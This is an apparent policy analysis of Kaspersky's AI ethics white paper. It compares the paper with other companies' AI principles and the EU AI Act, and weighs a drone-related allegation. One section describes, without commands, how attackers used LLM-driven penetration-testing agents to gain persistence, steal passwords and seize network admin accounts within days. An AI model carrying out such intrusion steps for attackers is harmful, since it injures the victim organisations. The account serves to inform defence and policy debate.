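The fifth principle commits Kaspersky to using AI "solely for defensive purposes". Transparency Centers are of little help in checking this, because inspecting an antivirus product's code does not show what else the company is working on or for whom. The white paper also does not define "defensive", although security companies routinely attack systems to protect them, as in the red-teaming that Kaspersky promises under the safety principle.

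An audience member in Kyoto questioned such a limit. He accepted that ethical rules might suit detecting attacks, but said that attackers "don't care about ethics" and that rules on how to respond to them, especially in active cyber defence, could leave defenders at a disadvantage.

Kazakova took this as a question about hacking back, which means breaking into an attacker's systems in retaliation. In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, she replies that most governments and companies have concluded that private organisations should not have the right to do this. Law enforcement has the legal mandate to step in, and the right response may depend on who the attacker is, since espionage can affect relations between two countries. She also argued that defenders should stay within domestic and international law, because behaving unethically adds to the instability they want to reduce.

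Her answer explains why a company should not retaliate, but it does not address the possibility that attackers will be faster, which has become a more serious problem since 2023. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an analysis Kaspersky published in November 2026 of attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which testers break into a system with its owner's permission. A person chose the targets and set the goals, and a language model on the attackers' server selected the commands. A small program with no AI of its own ran them on the victim's machine.

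The attackers had broken in by hand, explored for about a day and then gone quiet for two weeks. Once they deployed the agent, it secured lasting access and surveyed the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, stole passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. Three to four days after deploying the agent, the attackers controlled administrator accounts for the whole network.

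Other cases suggest that this one was not isolated. The security company CrowdStrike found that a group linked to China had used a different framework, ARTEX, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, although CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside only nine of them. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the attackers planted remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

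The audience member was therefore right that unscrupulous attackers gain a lot from AI. But these attacks are a much stronger argument for faster defence, which the fifth principle allows, than for hacking back. In the campaign that Kaspersky analysed, the program on the victim's machine depended on a remote server for every command. Blocking that connection would have cut the program off from the language model without touching the attackers' computers. CrowdStrike also noted that the agents in its case relied on familiar techniques. Attacks this fast do leave less time for human control.

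CyberStrikeAI also shows how hard it is to distinguish defensive from offensive software, a distinction the fifth principle depends on. A company can use it to test its own network, and a criminal can use the same software to attack someone else's.

### The drone allegation

The most serious public challenge to the pledge came on 29 April 2024, when InformNapalm, a volunteer group that investigates leaked documents, alleged that Kaspersky had helped develop neural networks for drones made by the Russian company Albatross. The article, *AlabugaLeaks. Part 2*, drew on documents that a pro-Ukrainian group called Cyber Resistance had taken from Albatross. Defence Blog's summary dates the link between the companies to 2018 and repeats InformNapalm's claim that they kept cooperating during the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Militarnyi's *Kaspersky Lab is involved in the development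 of Russian weapons*, the leaked material includes a presentation on "machine vision", which would let a drone's software automate searches.

Kaspersky denied involvement in military drones. It described its work with Albatross on neural networks as a humanitarian pilot project and said a distribution agreement between the companies had ended in 2022. Cybersecurity Help's *Hacktivists expose Kaspersky Lab's involvement in military drone development* also reports that Kaspersky says its products are for civilian use only.

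Both sides agree that Kaspersky and Albatross had a business relationship. Kaspersky makes Antidrone, a system for countering drones, which InformNapalm describes as a joint project with Albatross. The two sides disagree about what the companies did with neural networks and when they stopped cooperating.

InformNapalm's follow-up, which Censor.NET published as *Russian UAV manufacturer "Albatros" circumvents sanctions, uses SONY cameras*, helps establish the timeline. Albatross developed its M5 drone as a civilian aircraft and built only 30 in 2021. At the end of 2022, it agreed to supply 100 more to the company that runs Alabuga, a special economic zone where Russia produces military drones. Russian forces tested the M5 in combat in 2022 and 2023, more often to direct artillery fire than for reconnaissance. However, Albatross had been discussing sales with Myanmar's defence ministry since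 2020, which makes the drone's civilian past less clear-cut.

The follow-up offers only weak evidence that Kaspersky stayed involved. Albatross signed a contract in summer 2022 to supply an Antidrone system to Kazakhstan and was still arranging the export in March 2023. InformNapalm argued that because Kaspersky had not intervened, "we can assume that the cooperation has not been terminated". But a distributor completing an old order would leave the same paperwork. The follow-up also mentions that Albatross used neural networks to recognise objects, but does not attribute that software to Kaspersky.

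Several links in the allegation therefore remain unproven. The Record covered the leak when it first appeared, in *Ukrainian hacktivists claim to breach Russian drone developer*, but could not verify that the documents were authentic. Even if they are, public evidence does not establish that the drones Russia used in Ukraine carried Kaspersky software, or that the company knew of this use.

The alleged work from 2018 and the distribution agreement predate the October 2023 white paper, so neither could breach its pledge of purely defensive use. Continued work on military drones after that date would be hard to reconcile with the pledge, but InformNapalm's claim of continuing cooperation is based largely on inference.

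## Comparison with other companies' AI principles

Kaspersky's pledge to use AI only for defence is unusual among technology companies, but most of its other principles are common. This section compares Kaspersky's principles with statements from four other companies. Microsoft and Google develop general-purpose AI and also sell security products. Cisco makes networking equipment and security software. Darktrace, a British security company, is the closest match because its principles also deal specifically with AI in cybersecurity.

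### What the companies have in common

Two reviews of AI guidelines show which themes were common before Kaspersky wrote its principles. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 documents and sorted them by eight themes. Fairness appeared in every document, privacy and accountability each in 97%, and human control in 69%.

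By this measure, Kaspersky's list is missing fairness and accountability. Omitting human dignity, which El Fallah Seghrouchni called for in Kyoto, is less unusual, since Jobin and colleagues found it in only 13 documents. But how often a theme appears does not show how much it matters for malware detection, and most of these guidelines were about AI in general.

The table compares the white paper with Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, Google's *Our AI Principles*, Cisco's 2024 principles and Darktrace's *Towards Responsible AI in Cybersecurity*. "None" means that a company's principles contain no such commitment, though the company may still act on the issue.

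| Theme | Kaspersky | Microsoft | Google | Cisco | Darktrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how products use AI; make models interpretable | Make systems understandable | Share lessons from safety research | Tell users when and how products use AI | Let users review the AI's reasoning steps |
| Safety and security | Audits, red-teaming and other named measures | Make systems reliable, safe and secure | Testing, monitoring and safeguards | Secure development; tests against attacks | Continuous testing and red-teaming; few false positives |
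| Human control | Specialists monitor and correct systems | Part of accountability | "Appropriate human oversight" | No separate principle | User control, under "do no harm" |
| Privacy | Limit, pseudonymise or anonymise data | Respect privacy | Promote privacy | Keep data use permitted and proportional | Analyse mainly metadata, not content |
| Fairness | None | Treat all people fairly | Avoid unfair bias | Find and correct harmful bias | Keep results independent of gender, race and employment status |
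| Accountability | None | People answer for AI systems | Due diligence and feedback mechanisms | Impact assessments; a channel for concerns | None |
| Limits on use | Defensive purposes only | None | None since 2025 | None | None |
| Outside checking | Transparency Centers | None | None | None | ISO security and privacy certificates |

Kaspersky's safety principle is more concrete than Microsoft's or Google's. A customer can ask whether Kaspersky limits its use of third-party training data, or which of its models run in the cloud, but would find it much harder to ask a precise question about Microsoft's principle that AI should "perform reliably and safely".

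Darktrace is about as specific as Kaspersky but made the opposite design choice. Kaspersky favours cloud models, while Darktrace runs its algorithms on the customer's own systems and presents this as a way to protect privacy. Its software learns what normal activity looks like on those systems instead of relying on records of past attacks. Two security companies can endorse both privacy and security and still build very different products. Jobin and colleagues found the same problem in a larger set of documents, which used the same terms but differed widely on what they required.

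In two other respects, Darktrace commits to more than Kaspersky. Its accuracy principle includes minimising false positives, which Kaspersky's white paper does not mention by name. Darktrace also lets customers see how its software investigated an alert, including the lines of inquiry that did not lead to an incident. Kaspersky's promise of interpretable models does not guarantee customers this access.

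Kaspersky differs most from its larger competitors in its use of outside checks. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profits were the main proponents of audits, while companies tended to suggest technical solutions. Kaspersky offers both, although its Transparency Centers reveal little about how a trained model reaches its verdicts. Microsoft's red-teaming alliance with 18 universities, described in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), may be better suited to that problem. Red-teaming tests how a system behaves, which nobody can learn from source code alone.

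### Limits on use

Google used to have the industry's best-known limits on AI. It wrote its first AI principles in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. The privacy group EPIC recounts in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems.

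On 4 February 2025, Google removed those promises. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the deleted section also ruled out technologies "that cause or are likely to cause harm". In the current version, Google commits to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google has thus replaced a prohibition with its own assessment of benefits and risks.

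Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day. It argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". It added that its product policies still prohibited illegal use, among other things.

Kaspersky could drop its own pledge just as easily, because the white paper contains no procedure for changing the principles and no promise to announce or explain a change.

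Microsoft and Cisco have no comparable limit in their AI principles, but both have signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which began in 2018 with 34 companies and has since reached at least 162 signatories. In the founding text, signatories promise not to "help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere". This promise is broader than Kaspersky's because it covers everything a signatory does, not only its AI. It is also narrower, because a company could still help attack a target that it did not consider innocent. The group's current summary of its values is weaker and commits members to "not knowingly undermining" online security.

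In an August 2026 statement, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord said that companies may defend systems they own or have permission to protect, but should not hack back. It also said that when a government disrupts attackers' systems under clear legal authority, companies may give technical help within legal limits. Kaspersky's white paper offers no such guidance. If police asked the company to use its AI to help disable a criminal network's servers, the phrase "solely for defensive purposes" would not make clear whether it could agree.

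### Fairness, accountability and redress

Fairness in AI ethics usually means that a system should not treat people worse because of characteristics such as race or gender. This matters greatly when AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Cisco focuses its work on bias on such cases, which it defines as decisions that could affect people's legal or human rights. Malware detectors classify files, so this kind of fairness matters little for them. It matters more for products that monitor employees' network activity, which may explain why Darktrace addresses it. Kaspersky's managed detection service also monitors activity in its clients' organisations.

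A malware detector can still be unfair to software developers. Suppose a two-person company releases an accounting program for dentists. Few computers run it, and Kaspersky's training data may contain little that resembles it, so the model is more likely to misclassify it than to misclassify a new version of a popular browser. Kaspersky also skips a model for groups with many popular harmless programs, which could widen the difference because the accounting program is less likely to benefit.

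An illustrative calculation shows how an average can hide such a problem. Take one million harmless files, of which 10,000 come from small developers, and assume the false positive rate of 0.001% from Kaspersky's 2021 experiment. The detector then wrongly flags ten files. If five of them come from small developers, the rates are:

- small developers: 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05%
- everyone else: 5 ÷ 990,000 ≈ 0.0005%

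Small developers would face about 100 times the risk, but the overall rate would look as good as before. There seem to be no public figures on whether Kaspersky's products have such a gap. A fairness principle could commit the company to measuring false positives separately for different kinds of developers.

The dentists' software company would also need redress, a way to challenge the verdict and have it corrected. It could lose customers within days of a false alarm. Antivirus companies commonly recheck files that developers dispute, but Kaspersky does not commit in the white paper to doing so, explaining the result or meeting a deadline. Its closest commitment, under the privacy principle, is to ensure the "meaningful exercise of rights", which concerns personal data. Kaspersky also promises to inform customers about its AI, but this would be of little help to the developer, which may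 not be a customer.

Cisco makes a more complete commitment. Under its Responsible AI Framework, an AI governance team analyses reported incidents, brings in the people who can resolve them, and shares its findings with whoever reported them or with a wider group. A committee of senior executives from departments including engineering, legal affairs and human rights reviews reports of bias. Cisco still judges its own conduct, but people who complain can at least find out who should respond.

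Microsoft backs its accountability principle with internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and reviews products before release. From July 2025 to June 2026, it conducted more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features. These numbers suggest that Microsoft has a real organisation to apply its principles, but they do not measure how often a review led it to change or cancel a product.

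### Whether principles matter without enforcement

A company can publish ethical principles and carry on as before. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, because many AI guidelines resemble the classic principles of medical ethics. The comparison found that AI development lacks four things:

- common aims and a duty to put the interests of the people it serves first;
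- a professional history with established norms;
- proven methods for turning principles into practice;
- strong legal and professional accountability.

Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on broad principles may hide deep political and ethical disagreements.

The objection applies only partly to antivirus software. Kaspersky and its customers both want to stop malware, and the security industry has norms, such as giving software makers time to fix a vulnerability before disclosing it. Testers can also measure detection rates and false positives, so some of the safety principle is easier to put into practice than a general promise of ethical AI. Accountability is weaker, because no professional body can penalise Kaspersky for breaking its AI principles, whereas a doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise.

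*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges the criticism that AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, but proposes using them as a standard for internal audits. Before a company releases a system, its auditors would check whether the system meets the company's declared principles. This works only if the principles are specific enough. An auditor could test a system against Kaspersky's pledge to use AI "solely for defensive purposes", at least once the company had defined "defensive". Kaspersky's promise of interpretable models is too vague to test this way.

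Outsiders can also use published principles. Journalists and campaigners could show exactly what Google had abandoned in 2025 because the company had put its limits in writing. The allegation about Kaspersky and drones is also more serious because the company has promised to use AI only for defence. The white paper links that promise to Kaspersky's reputation, which it describes as a vital asset. But bad publicity is a weak form of enforcement, and it did not lead Google to restore the limits on weapons and surveillance to its principles.

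### The AI Pact and the AI Act

Companies can also sign the EU's AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges that they did not write themselves. The pledges are meant to prepare companies for their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission states that more than 230 companies have signed and that the pledges are not legally binding.

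The pact is still somewhat stronger than a company's own principles. The Commission drafted the pledges and revised them after consulting interested organisations, so a signatory cannot word them to suit itself. The Commission also invited companies to report publicly on their progress after a year.

Kaspersky joined in November 2024 and announced this on 13 January 2025. Kaspersky (2025) listed the three core commitments that all signatories make:

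- adopt a strategy for governing AI and work towards compliance with the AI Act;
- identify any AI systems that the Act would class as high-risk;
- improve staff members' understanding of AI.

It also made three optional pledges: to assess foreseeable risks to the rights of people its AI might affect, to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and to inform employees about AI used in their workplace. The first pledge goes further than the white paper and could cover some questions of fairness.

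Some of Kaspersky's competitors also joined. Microsoft, Google and Cisco are on the Commission's list, though Darktrace is not. Palo Alto Networks (2024), another security company, was among the first signatories that September and announced the same three core commitments.

*Going beyond the baseline*, Kaspersky's one-year progress report by Shlychkova and Fonarev, provides substantial evidence on AI literacy. The company introduced a compulsory online AI course for all employees, launched a course on the security of large language models, and held workshops for small businesses in Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. On governance, Shlychkova and Fonarev mention internal security policies for people who operate or use AI, but they do not report which systems the company examined for high-risk uses, what risks to people's rights it found, or what it told its employees about AI in the workplace.

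The report therefore gives detailed evidence for only one of the six pledges. The European Commission's summary, *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, gives no results for individual companies, so it adds no detail on the other five. It states that all signatories have started internal processes to meet the three core commitments and that more than half went further, for instance by offering free training or helping smaller companies.

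Shlychkova and Fonarev also report that the Commission selected Kaspersky's initiatives for its repository of AI literacy practices and gave "particular recognition" to the ethical principles and other work. The repository is a public collection of examples, such as training courses and workshops, that other organisations can learn from. The Commission relaunched it in November 2025 with more than 40 examples.

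A listing shows that the Commission considered a practice worth sharing, but it does not certify the practice or the company's products. In *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025), the European Commission stated that publication does not imply "either endorsement or evaluation in any way". Copying a listed practice does not automatically create a presumption of compliance with Article 4, the AI Act's provision on AI literacy. Kaspersky's phrase "particular recognition" suggests more approval than this disclaimer supports.

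Unlike both kinds of voluntary commitment, the AI Act is enforceable with fines. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk systems, such as AI that employers use to select job applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties cover much of what is missing from Kaspersky's list.

However, an ordinary malware detector appears to fall outside the high-risk category. The category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, but the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. Classification depends on the product's purpose, so a security company cannot assume that everything it sells is exempt. Software that also rated employees' behaviour for their managers could count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI for monitoring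 and evaluating workers.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital rules. It would postpone the duties for systems on the high-risk list from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and replace companies' legal duty to ensure AI literacy with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage it. In the consultation, Kaspersky asked for a clearer distinction between high-risk AI and AI used for protection, according to Shlychkova and Fonarev. This would make the law more predictable, but it would also help Kaspersky keep its products out of the strictest category.

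The AI Act does not make Kaspersky's voluntary principles binding for most of the company's malware detection. It offers even less support for the defensive-only pledge, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
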